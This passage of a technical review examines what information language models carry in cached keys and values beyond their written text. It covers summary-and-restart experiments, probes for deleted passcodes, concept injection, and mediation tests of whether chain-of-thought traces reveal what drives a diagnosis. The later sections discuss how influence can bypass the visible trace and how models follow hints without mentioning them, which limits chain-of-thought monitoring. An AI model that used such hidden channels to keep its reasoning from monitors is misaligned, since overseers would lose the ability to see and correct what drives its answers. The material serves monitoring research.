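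The training had two stages. In the first, the models learned the format from existing traces, which another language model had summarised, and could attend to everything. In the second, text after a summary could no longer attend to the block before it. The format lowers accuracy somewhat. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-8B scored 57.3 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for a control model that learned from the same traces without blocks or summaries. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 72.6 and 74.1 per cent.

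The model writes each summary while it can still attend to the block, so the summary's cache entries are normally computed with the block in view. To recompute them without the block, Kontonis and colleagues had the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint write each summary as usual, then discarded the cache and reran the model on only the prompt and the summaries. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 66.1 per cent with the original entries and 50.8 per cent with the recomputed ones.

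They ran each of the 30 problems 64 times in the first condition but only 8 times in the second. Allowing for sampling noise, the true difference on these 30 problems is between about 9 and 22 points, so the loss on them is real.

The summary text is identical only up to each recomputation. After that, the model continues from a different cache, so it writes a different next block and then a different next summary. The 15 points therefore include the later effects of the first difference over a whole solution, and much of that effect passes through the text.

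### Looking for a deleted passcode

To find out what the kept entries contain, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of traces on AIME 2025 problems. The summaries were unrelated to the passcode. They ran the model over each trace, masking each block once its summary was complete, and collected the keys and values at the summary tokens. They then trained a probe to predict each digit from those keys and values. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data. Random guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits right.

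They used 15,000 samples for each model and probed two layers, the fourth and the last. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Qwen3-32B has 64. The table shows the average percentage of digits the probe predicted correctly.

| Summary | Qwen3-8B, 4th layer | Qwen3-8B, last layer | Qwen3-32B, 4th layer | Qwen3-32B, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, which could attend to the passcode | 51.6 | 64.9 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
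| Third, which could not | 10.8 | 26.5 | 12.8 | 22.4 |

With both layers together, the probe reached 65.2 and 71.2 per cent for the second summary, and 26.7 and 23.0 per cent for the third. It stayed at chance for the first summary, which comes before the passcode.

The third summary could have received the digits only indirectly, either from the second summary's cache entries or through the third block, which could attend to the second summary. Either route takes at least two attention steps, each in a higher layer than the one before. Only three layers run before the fourth layer computes its keys and values, which may be why the probe found almost nothing at that layer.

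The last layer is a poor place to look for information the model uses later, because only attention in that layer can read its entries. Middle layers would be more informative, but the experiment did not include them. The passcode was also irrelevant to the problem. The probe shows that details of a deleted block survive in later entries, but not that losing such details caused the 15-point drop.

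Kontonis and colleagues call the channel architectural because they also found it in a four-layer toy model, where the probe's accuracy stayed between 17 and 19 per cent while the model's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent. The architecture makes the channel possible, but the trained weights determine what information it carries. Some of the toy results are also weaker than they look. The probe scored 13.1 per cent on first-layer entries, which can't contain anything from a masked block because the model computes them from each token separately. This small excess over chance must come from the text or from noise. Seven blocks after the digits, the probe scored no higher than 13.1 per cent in the last layer.

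### Missing information or unfamiliar entries

The 15-point drop has a second possible explanation. Kontonis and colleagues trained their checkpoint only with summary entries that the model had computed with the block in view, so the restart condition used a kind of entry that was absent from training. That mismatch might have lowered accuracy even if the kept entries held nothing useful beyond the text.

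The training also encouraged the model to use the cache channel. Training on a later token adjusts what the model stores in the cache at the positions of an earlier summary. If a later block needed information that a summary left out, the model could therefore learn to store it in the summary's cache entries. It could not learn to add the information to the summary's text, because the training data fixed the wording.

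A second training run could separate the explanations. It would start from the same first-stage checkpoint and use the same data, but later text would read summary entries computed without the block. This requires two copies of each summary. One copy sees the block and teaches the model to write the summary, and the other doesn't see it and supplies the entries for later text. If the resulting model scored about 66 per cent with restarts, unfamiliar entries would explain the original loss. A score near 51 per cent would mean that the model needed information from the block. (*AbridgeKV* (2026), a method that compresses blocks into the entries of learned pause tokens, likewise trains its model to read them.)

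Testing with a cache transplant would take fewer resources. The experimenter would rewrite a block so that its summary still fits but other details change, then compute the summary's cache entries with the rewritten block visible. The model would have been trained with entries of this kind, but these would contain the wrong details. If accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, that would mean those details did not matter. A fall would be harder to interpret, because wrong details could lower accuracy even if the model could do as well without any. *MEMENTO* includes neither test, so the share of the 15 points that comes from lost information is unknown.

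### Restarting from text alone

Other methods clear the cache at regular intervals and pass on only text. If a model needed hidden information from earlier blocks, it should do badly with these methods.

In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in segments of up to 4,000 tokens, with a summary after each. Each new segment starts from the question and the latest summary, which covers all the reasoning so far. The paper compares these models with others trained on the same traces left whole. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher when trained to reason segment by segment, both on AIME 2024 (44.0 per cent against 32.9) and on MATH-500 (91.3 against 89.5). The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored slightly lower on MATH-500 (93.1 per cent against 93.9).

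These results show that a model trained to restart from text can match or exceed one that keeps its whole cache. The gains may not come from losing the cache, because models that reason in one piece can run out of room before they reach an answer. The 7B model also wrote somewhat more with restarts, averaging 6,750 tokens per answer compared with 5,990 without them.

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) have the model carry over its own words instead of a summary. The model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, the software clears the cache and builds a new prompt from the question, the first hundred tokens of the trace and the last 4,000 tokens. The model processes this prompt from scratch, so the new cache entries contain nothing from the deleted text. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model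 trained this way with reinforcement learning matched or slightly exceeded the same model trained to reason in one piece for 24,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters also kept most of their usual accuracy under these restarts without additional training. The largest is the model whose traces Bogdan and colleagues mapped. Traces shorter than 8,000 tokens never reach a restart, so easy problems barely test the method. For longer traces, the result suggests that the last few thousand tokens usually contain what the model needs to continue.

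This is compatible with the loss in *MEMENTO*. Four thousand tokens of the model's own reasoning contain far more information than a 194-token summary, and a model that reprocesses those tokens can recompute many intermediate results. The 15-point loss therefore measures how one model came to divide its state between terse summaries and their cached entries, not the limit of what text can carry.

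### What remains after the window moves on

Restart methods change the text and the cache together, so they can't show what a kept cache entry adds when the text stays the same. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this in five existing models without training them. Each model processed a prompt with a cache that kept only the latest 512 entries. For comparison, the model processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch. The prompt gave a secret code, continued with unrelated text, and ended by asking for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

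When the code was the oldest token in the window, the phrase that identified it as the secret had already dropped out. In one version of the task, the models then chose the right answer 95.8 per cent of the time on average with the rolling cache and 40.2 per cent with the recomputed window. Both conditions had the same 512 tokens, but only the rolling cache's entry for the code was computed while the phrase was still in the window.

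Unfamiliar entries can't explain the rolling cache's advantage, because the recomputed window is an ordinary prompt. The rolling cache is the unusual condition, at least for the three models designed without sliding-window attention.

In a harder test, the code had also left the window. With the code's entry one step out of the last token's reach, accuracy with the rolling cache ranged from 32 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 97 per cent for Mistral 7B and 100 per cent for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. But the code was still in reach while the model processed all but the last token of the closing question, which was about ten tokens long. The model could therefore have copied the code into the cache entry of an earlier question token, where the last token could still access it. The result shows that information can be transferred over a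 few tokens when the model has already processed part of the question.

A third experiment removed this possibility. The model first read an instruction saying that a secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code came later, and the code left the window at least 32 tokens before the end, so no part of the question could attend to it. The model therefore had to pass the code on before the question appeared, although the instruction had announced a memory test. With up to 256 tokens between the instruction and the code, Muse Glimmer chose the right answer in 95.4 per cent of trials and Mistral in 54.2 per cent. With 512 tokens or more between them, the figures were 62.9 and 39.9 per cent, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

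In principle, information could travel much further. Each layer can move it at most $W-1$ positions within a window of $W$, so $L$ layers allow a distance of

$$L\,(W-1)$$

For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, this range is 32 × 511 = 16,352 tokens. The measured accuracies show that the models reliably use little of it. Low scores may also be partly due to the rolling cache dropping the first tokens of the prompt, which many heads attend to by default. Mistral and Muse Glimmer are both designed with sliding-window attention, which may help them pass information on. But they also differ from the other models in size and training, so DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models to test whether the design helps.

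### Hiding a record without rebuilding what came after it

A secret code is a single token that the model only has to repeat. *Positions Are Not Facts* tests whether relations between several facts also survive in later entries. In one example, the model is given a history in which Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the creator to Stanton. When asked who employs the creator, the model should answer "Pixar" if the question is about the current state and "Dark Horse Comics" if it is about the earlier records.

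The researchers masked the outdated record so the question and answer could not attend to it. In a second condition, they also rebuilt all later cache entries with the record hidden, keeping every token in its original position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 600 questions of each type.

| Model | Earlier records, masked | Earlier records, masked and rebuilt | Current records, masked | Current records, masked and rebuilt |
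|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 32.7 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 44.8 | 84.2 | 95.7 |

With the full history, the three models answered 88.2, 85.8 and 97.0 per cent of the questions about earlier records correctly. Masking the old record therefore lowered their accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points, and rebuilding the later entries lowered it by another 20 to 41. In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer was still in the remaining text, but the models had apparently lost the link that identified which company to name.

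This is better evidence for lost information than the drop in *MEMENTO*, because the rebuilt entries improved the answers about current records, though for Llama the gain was within the margin of error. If the models had just been unfamiliar with the rebuilt entries, both kinds of answer should have got worse. The original entries seem to have still linked Abe Sapien to Mignola, which made one question easier to answer and the other harder.

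The experiment also rules out position as the cause. When the researchers removed the masked entries and moved the later ones up to close the gap, without recomputing their content, accuracy on earlier records changed by at most 1.2 points. This result is also relevant to *MEMENTO*, because a fresh pass over a shortened text can move the summaries to earlier positions.

Some details survive less well than others. In another task, one record gives a duration as 12 hours, and a later record changes the number to 18 with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When the researchers masked only the old number, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer with the right unit in all 60 cases. When they masked the whole first record, it did so in 36. When they deleted that record from the text and recomputed the cache, it did so in only 3, which suggests that the later cache entries in the original run often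 preserved the unit.

Zeroing a cache entry has a different effect from masking it. A mask sets the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. Zeroing only the key makes the score $q \cdot 0 = 0$, so the position still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax sum, and the head reads the old value with a weight that no longer depends on how well the query and key match. Zeroing only the value leaves the position's attention weight unchanged but adds nothing to the head's output, so less weight remains for other positions. Neither change affects information already copied into later entries. In tests on nine models, no form of zeroing strengthened the preference for the new fact while preserving answers about confirmed and unrelated facts in every model.

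Related work also suggests that the cache holds more than the text. According to *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026), *Models Take Notes* showed that models write conclusions into later cache entries while processing a prompt, and *KVEraser* found traces of deleted text in later entries and trained a method to counteract them.

### Injecting a concept into the cache

An experimenter can also add something to the cache that was never in the text, instead of deleting text. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to test whether a model can report that someone has altered its earlier internal states.

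They first derived a direction for each of nine concepts, such as "cats" or "death", from the difference between prompts that ask for the concept and prompts that ask for anything at all. They then ran the model over a fixed first message and a fixed reply while adding one of these directions to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42 of 64. They stopped adding it before the second message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes". The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in this probability had to come through the cached entries.

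With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how information moves through the cache and reported earlier evidence that models can detect injections. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent.

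The injection did not make the model say "yes" to everything. Answers to obvious factual questions changed by less than 0.2 points, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the answer about injected thoughts. But the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points on questions the model tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions, these answers changed more than the answer about injected thoughts.

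The internal states also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and used the logit lens to read the highest-scoring number from layers near the top. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits. The readout provided 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 bits with the explanatory document, and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. With that best prompt, the readout nearly always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

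For the yes-or-no question, the logit lens showed the largest effect around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent after an injection. That probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so an experimenter who only sampled answers could miss information that had reached the upper layers. The wording also had a large effect. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the explanatory document lowered the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, whereas it raised the average in the Qwen model.

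Researchers disagree about whether such results count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models could not reliably tell changes to their activations from matched changes to the input, which suggests that the models detect something unusual without recognising its source. Lederman and Mahowald object that reading out a concept shows only that the injection's effects persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this objection and claim only that the model can report some interventions.

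That narrower claim is enough for carried state, because it means a later pass can pick up information from cached entries that the written tokens don't contain, and that this information can affect the answer. But the experimenters put the concept there by adding a strong signal in 22 layers at once, and there may be no text that would produce such entries. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model stores comparable information by itself during ordinary generation. The deletion experiments and the transplants between filler positions are better evidence for that, because the model computed those entries from real text.

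Researchers could learn more about ordinary generation from an injection if its size and direction came from natural differences. They could run the same sentence after two different passages, measure the difference between its cached entries, and add only that difference to the cache in a third run. If the model's answer still changed, the model would be responding to a signal that ordinary text can produce.

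## Changing the prompt while the cached reasoning is held fixed

An ordinary fact in the prompt can replace an injected signal. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a fact influences a diagnosis if the trace never gives it as a reason. They had a model reason about a patient without one piece of information, then added that information to the prompt, kept the cached reasoning as it was, and checked whether the answer changed.

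The main model was Qwen3-8B. Its main task was to read 22 attributes of a patient, including laboratory values, and choose one of ten thyroid diagnoses. The two attributes that matter here are the patient's sex and "query on thyroxine", a record entry that usually appears in the prompt as a statement that the patient has no query about using thyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

### A lower bound from two answer rates

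For each patient, the researchers deleted an attribute from the prompt and compared the share of correct answers with the attribute, $p_1$, and without it, $p_0$. The total effect is the difference between the two, and dividing it by $p_1$ gives the bound:

$$TE = p_1 - p_0, \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 runs with the attribute and in 400 of 1,000 without it. However the two sets of runs are paired one-to-one, at most 400 of the 500 correct answers with the attribute can have a correct partner. At least 100 of the 500, or 20 per cent, would therefore not have occurred without the attribute. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Learning to Be Monitored*, without assuming anything about how the runs in a pair are related.

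The true share can be higher than $R$. If a model always relies on a laboratory value, and answers correctly every time with it but only half the time without it, $R$ is only 50 per cent.

The bound applies to a set of answers and can't be used to tell which ones the attribute influenced. In one published trace, for a 61-year-old man, Qwen3-8B classifies his total thyroxine level as normal and correctly diagnoses compensated hypothyroidism. In a trace from the prompt without his sex, it classifies the same level as "a bit low" and diagnoses primary hypothyroidism. But it does the same in a trace from the prompt that omits only his age. Answers also change by chance between samples, which is why Bürger and colleagues needed so many runs.

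They used 1,000 traces per condition to select cases and up to 1,000 new ones to measure them, because with a single batch, selection would favour cases in which chance had inflated the total effect. They kept only patients for whom the attribute raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points and for whom the model gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1 per cent when it had to answer without a trace. For these patients, $R$ averaged 19 per cent for sex and 24 per cent for the query on thyroxine. These averages don't apply to all patients, since the selection leaves out those for whom the attribute made little difference.

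Another language model judged whether each trace used the attribute to argue for or against a diagnosis. Repeating "61-year-old male" at the start did not count. For both attributes, the share of correct answers whose traces used the attribute in this way was close to zero. If, for example, that share were 1 per cent and $R$ were 20 per cent, at most 5 per cent of the answers that depended on the attribute could have had such a trace.

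Deleting a sentence removes both its wording and its information. The researchers required an effect in more than five patients to rule out quirks of a single prompt, but a sentence that mentions thyroxine could affect many prompts in the same way whatever it says about the patient. Changing "male" to "female", or replacing the query with a neutral sentence of equal length, would help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the information.

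### Freezing the trace

The total effect doesn't show when the attribute acts. The model might finish its reasoning and take the patient's sex into account only as it answers, or the patient's sex might affect the reasoning from the start. Causal mediation analysis separates a direct effect, which bypasses an intermediate step, from an indirect effect that passes through it. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied this to written reasoning by changing the question while keeping the reasoning chain fixed. Bürger and colleagues kept the cache fixed as well:

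1. They take a trace that the model wrote without the attribute and force an early answer at 20 evenly spaced points.
2. They find the earliest of these points after which the most likely answer no longer changes.
3. They run the model on the prompt without the attribute, the trace up to that point and the words "The final answer is:", and store the keys and values at every layer.
4. They swap the prompt's entries for those from a prompt that includes the attribute. The trace and the answer phrase keep their old tokens and their old entries.
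5. They process only the last token before the answer again and read off the probability of the correct diagnosis.

The direct effect is the change in this probability,

$$DE = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt with attribute}, H_0) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt without attribute}, H_0)$$

where $H_0$ is the frozen state of the trace. Only one forward pass can combine the new information with the old reasoning.

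The point has to differ from trace to trace. Early on, the model has not reasoned enough to reach the diagnosis with or without the attribute. By the end, the trace usually contains the answer, which the model then repeats.

Adding the attribute makes the prompt longer, so the trace would normally start at a later position. Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens without the attribute and 312 with it. The frozen keys contain the rotations for a trace that starts at position 300. If the longer prompt were numbered from 0, its last 12 tokens would have the same positions as the first 12 of the trace. Bürger and colleagues therefore shift the longer prompt back by the difference in length, which in this example puts it at positions −12 to 299. The shift keeps all distances within the prompt the same, so it doesn't change what the model computes there.

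Another problem was that rounding error differed between short and long texts. At the precision used here, it shifted some probabilities by up to about 0.1, which is more than the smallest total effect the researchers accepted. They removed the discrepancy by taking both sets of entries from runs of equal length.

### Small direct effects

The test used 13 patients with compensated hypothyroidism for sex and 14 for the query on thyroxine, with 1,000 traces per patient. The average direct effect was about 7 per cent of the total effect for sex and about 14 per cent for the query. If either attribute raised accuracy by 20 points in full runs, adding it just before the answer would raise the probability of the correct diagnosis by only about 1.4 points for sex or 2.8 points for the query.

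If the model used the attribute mainly in a final adjustment, adding it at that stage should have produced most of the total effect. Bürger and colleagues conclude that most of the attribute's influence enters while the model is writing the trace, and that this influence largely can't be applied separately from the reasoning.

However, the choice of point may make the direct effect look too small. In individual traces, the probability of the correct answer mostly rises in one jump. The selected point comes after the most likely answer has settled, so the model may already be nearly certain. An influence strong enough to raise a probability from 50 to 69 per cent would raise one of 99 per cent only to about 99.5. An attribute that could have changed the answer in a single pass just before the jump might therefore have little effect just after it. The experiment uses only 20 points per trace,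 so it can locate the jump only to within a twentieth of the text.

The influence would then still occur inside the trace, but it could be confined to one decisive pass. The average direct effect was larger in the middle of the trace than at either end.

### The same tokens with a recomputed cache

Freezing holds both the tokens and their cached entries fixed, so a small direct effect can't show whether the missing influence would have passed through the text channel or the cache channel. To separate them, the experimenter has to keep the tokens but recompute their entries with the attribute in the prompt. This resembles the restart test of Kontonis and colleagues, who recomputed the cache of a summary while leaving its text unchanged. Bürger and colleagues report the comparison in an appendix:

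| Attribute | Effect with tokens and cache fixed | Effect with tokens fixed and cache recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient sex | about 7% of the total effect | about 8% |
| Query on thyroxine | about 14% | about 22% |

In the right-hand column, the attribute can affect every cached entry from the first token of the trace onwards, but about 92 per cent of the total effect for sex and 78 per cent for the query are still missing. The missing part seems to depend on the model writing different tokens, which suggests that the text channel is the main route. For the query, the cache channel may add another 8 per cent of the total effect. The one-point difference for sex is too small to interpret with 13 patients.

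These shares are approximate, because the direct effects come from forced answers partway through a trace and the total effects come from complete runs. Both columns also use the point at which the answer has settled, so both may underestimate the effect of changing the cache earlier. The cache also plays a part in the influence that passes through the text, because a model has to read a patient's sex from cached entries before that fact can change its choice of words. Those entries can be the prompt's own or later ones that have taken in the information.

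When Macar and colleagues moved text written with a misleading hint to a prompt without the hint, the text alone still made the hinted answer more likely. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30 per cent less often. So a hint can act by making the model less likely to reconsider, which leaves no reference to the hint in the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, likewise found that traces that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its influence. Doing the same for the thyroid attributes, by moving text from a prompt that includes the patient's sex to one that doesn't, would measure how much influence the text carries by itself.

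### Influence spread over many passes

A small influence on many choices can have a large effect on the answer. Suppose a trace contains 101 independent judgements that each favour one of two diagnoses, and the majority decides. If each judgement has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, so does the final diagnosis. If an attribute raises the chance for each judgement to 52 per cent, the final diagnosis is correct 65.6 per cent of the time. The total effect is 15.6 points and $R$ is 24 per cent, the same as for the query on thyroxine.

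Raising the probability of just one judgement from 50 to 52 per cent would increase overall accuracy by only about 0.16 points, far too little to detect by resampling a sentence 100 times. Each judgement could also come with a sensible medical reason. A person reading the trace would find no step at which the patient's sex determined the answer, and no single pass would have had to determine it.

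The example shows only that thinly spread influence could produce the measured effects. Bürger and colleagues suggest such subtle bias as one of three explanations. The model might also use the attribute implicitly, for instance by applying different normal ranges for men and women without saying so. Or it might reason about the attribute explicitly in its internal states but leave it out of the text. A small direct effect is compatible with all three.

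The jumps in single traces don't settle the question either, because a forced answer shows only which diagnosis is most probable at that point, and this can change suddenly after many small shifts. The probability of the correct answer rises steadily when averaged over traces and patients, but an average of sudden jumps at different places would look the same.

One could test this by including the attribute only while the model writes one quarter of the trace, then recomputing the cache without it before the model continues. Similar effects for all four quarters would support a spread-out influence. The effects might instead be uneven, since the question had the most weight near the start of the output and again past the middle in Wei and colleagues' scores.

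### When the trace has to show the influence

These results seem to conflict with Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that necessary reasoning is usually visible. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) describe the original experiment and repeat its main test in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models hard science questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. A simple hint stated that answer in metadata around the question, and the models often followed it without saying so. A complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the answer. Models then chose the hinted answer about as often as expected without a hint, and when they did follow the hint, the calculation was often in the trace.

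Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of eleven models from six families. With simple hints, models followed the hint without acknowledging it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. With complex hints, this difference was near zero for most models. The largest exception, Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, was given a different kind of complex hint from the others. Models may follow complex hints less often because they can't work them out silently, but they may also be less willing to act on a hint once they have to work it out in writing. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

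Much depends on the claim. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an association of AI companies, monitoring a model's reasoning works best against harms that require complex reasoning. To reconcile the findings, Bürger and colleagues ask what the trace is necessary for, and distinguish four levels:

- At level 0, the model may not need the trace at all, so the trace could be a justification for an answer it has already reached.
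- At level 1, the model needs the trace to reach the answer but could still take the attribute into account separately. For example, it might spend many passes converting laboratory values and then allow for the patient's age in a single pass.
- At level 2, the model can't process the attribute separately from the trace. This includes an attribute that slightly biases many passes devoted to other parts of the problem.
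- At level 3.*m*, processing the attribute takes at least $m$ consecutive passes devoted mainly to it.

The thyroid results are at level 1 or higher because of the requirement that the model can almost never give the correct diagnosis without a trace. The small direct effects are the evidence for level 2. Bürger and colleagues think the complex hints used by Emmons and colleagues very likely reached level 3.*m*, and they expect an influence to become visible at that level if $m$ is large enough.

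The depth limit gives some support to this view, because a model must write out intermediate results when a hint takes too many steps to decode in one pass. But the patient's sex needs no decoding, and the model can read it from the prompt's cached entries on every pass. The model can therefore use it throughout a long and necessary trace without writing anything about it.

Models may also reason in writing when they don't need to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this tendency from the need to do so, and Dhoot and colleagues found signs of it. They tried five kinds of calculated hint, some of which certain models could decode without a trace. Yet the rate at which a model followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30 per cent for any kind. Conversely, Bürger and colleagues found cases in which Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B gave the answer suggested by a simple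 hint only after writing a trace, and the trace often still didn't mention the hint. In those cases, the omission can't be explained by the trace justifying an answer the model already had.

The prediction for level 3.*m* is also hard to test, because nobody has a reliable way to count the passes a model uses to process one attribute. Counting sentences about the attribute would make the prediction true by definition. A model can also work on a problem while it writes filler tokens, so consecutive passes don't guarantee visible reasoning. A test would need an attribute that takes more sequential steps to process than a single pass can perform, and the evidence for this would have to be independent of the text of the trace.
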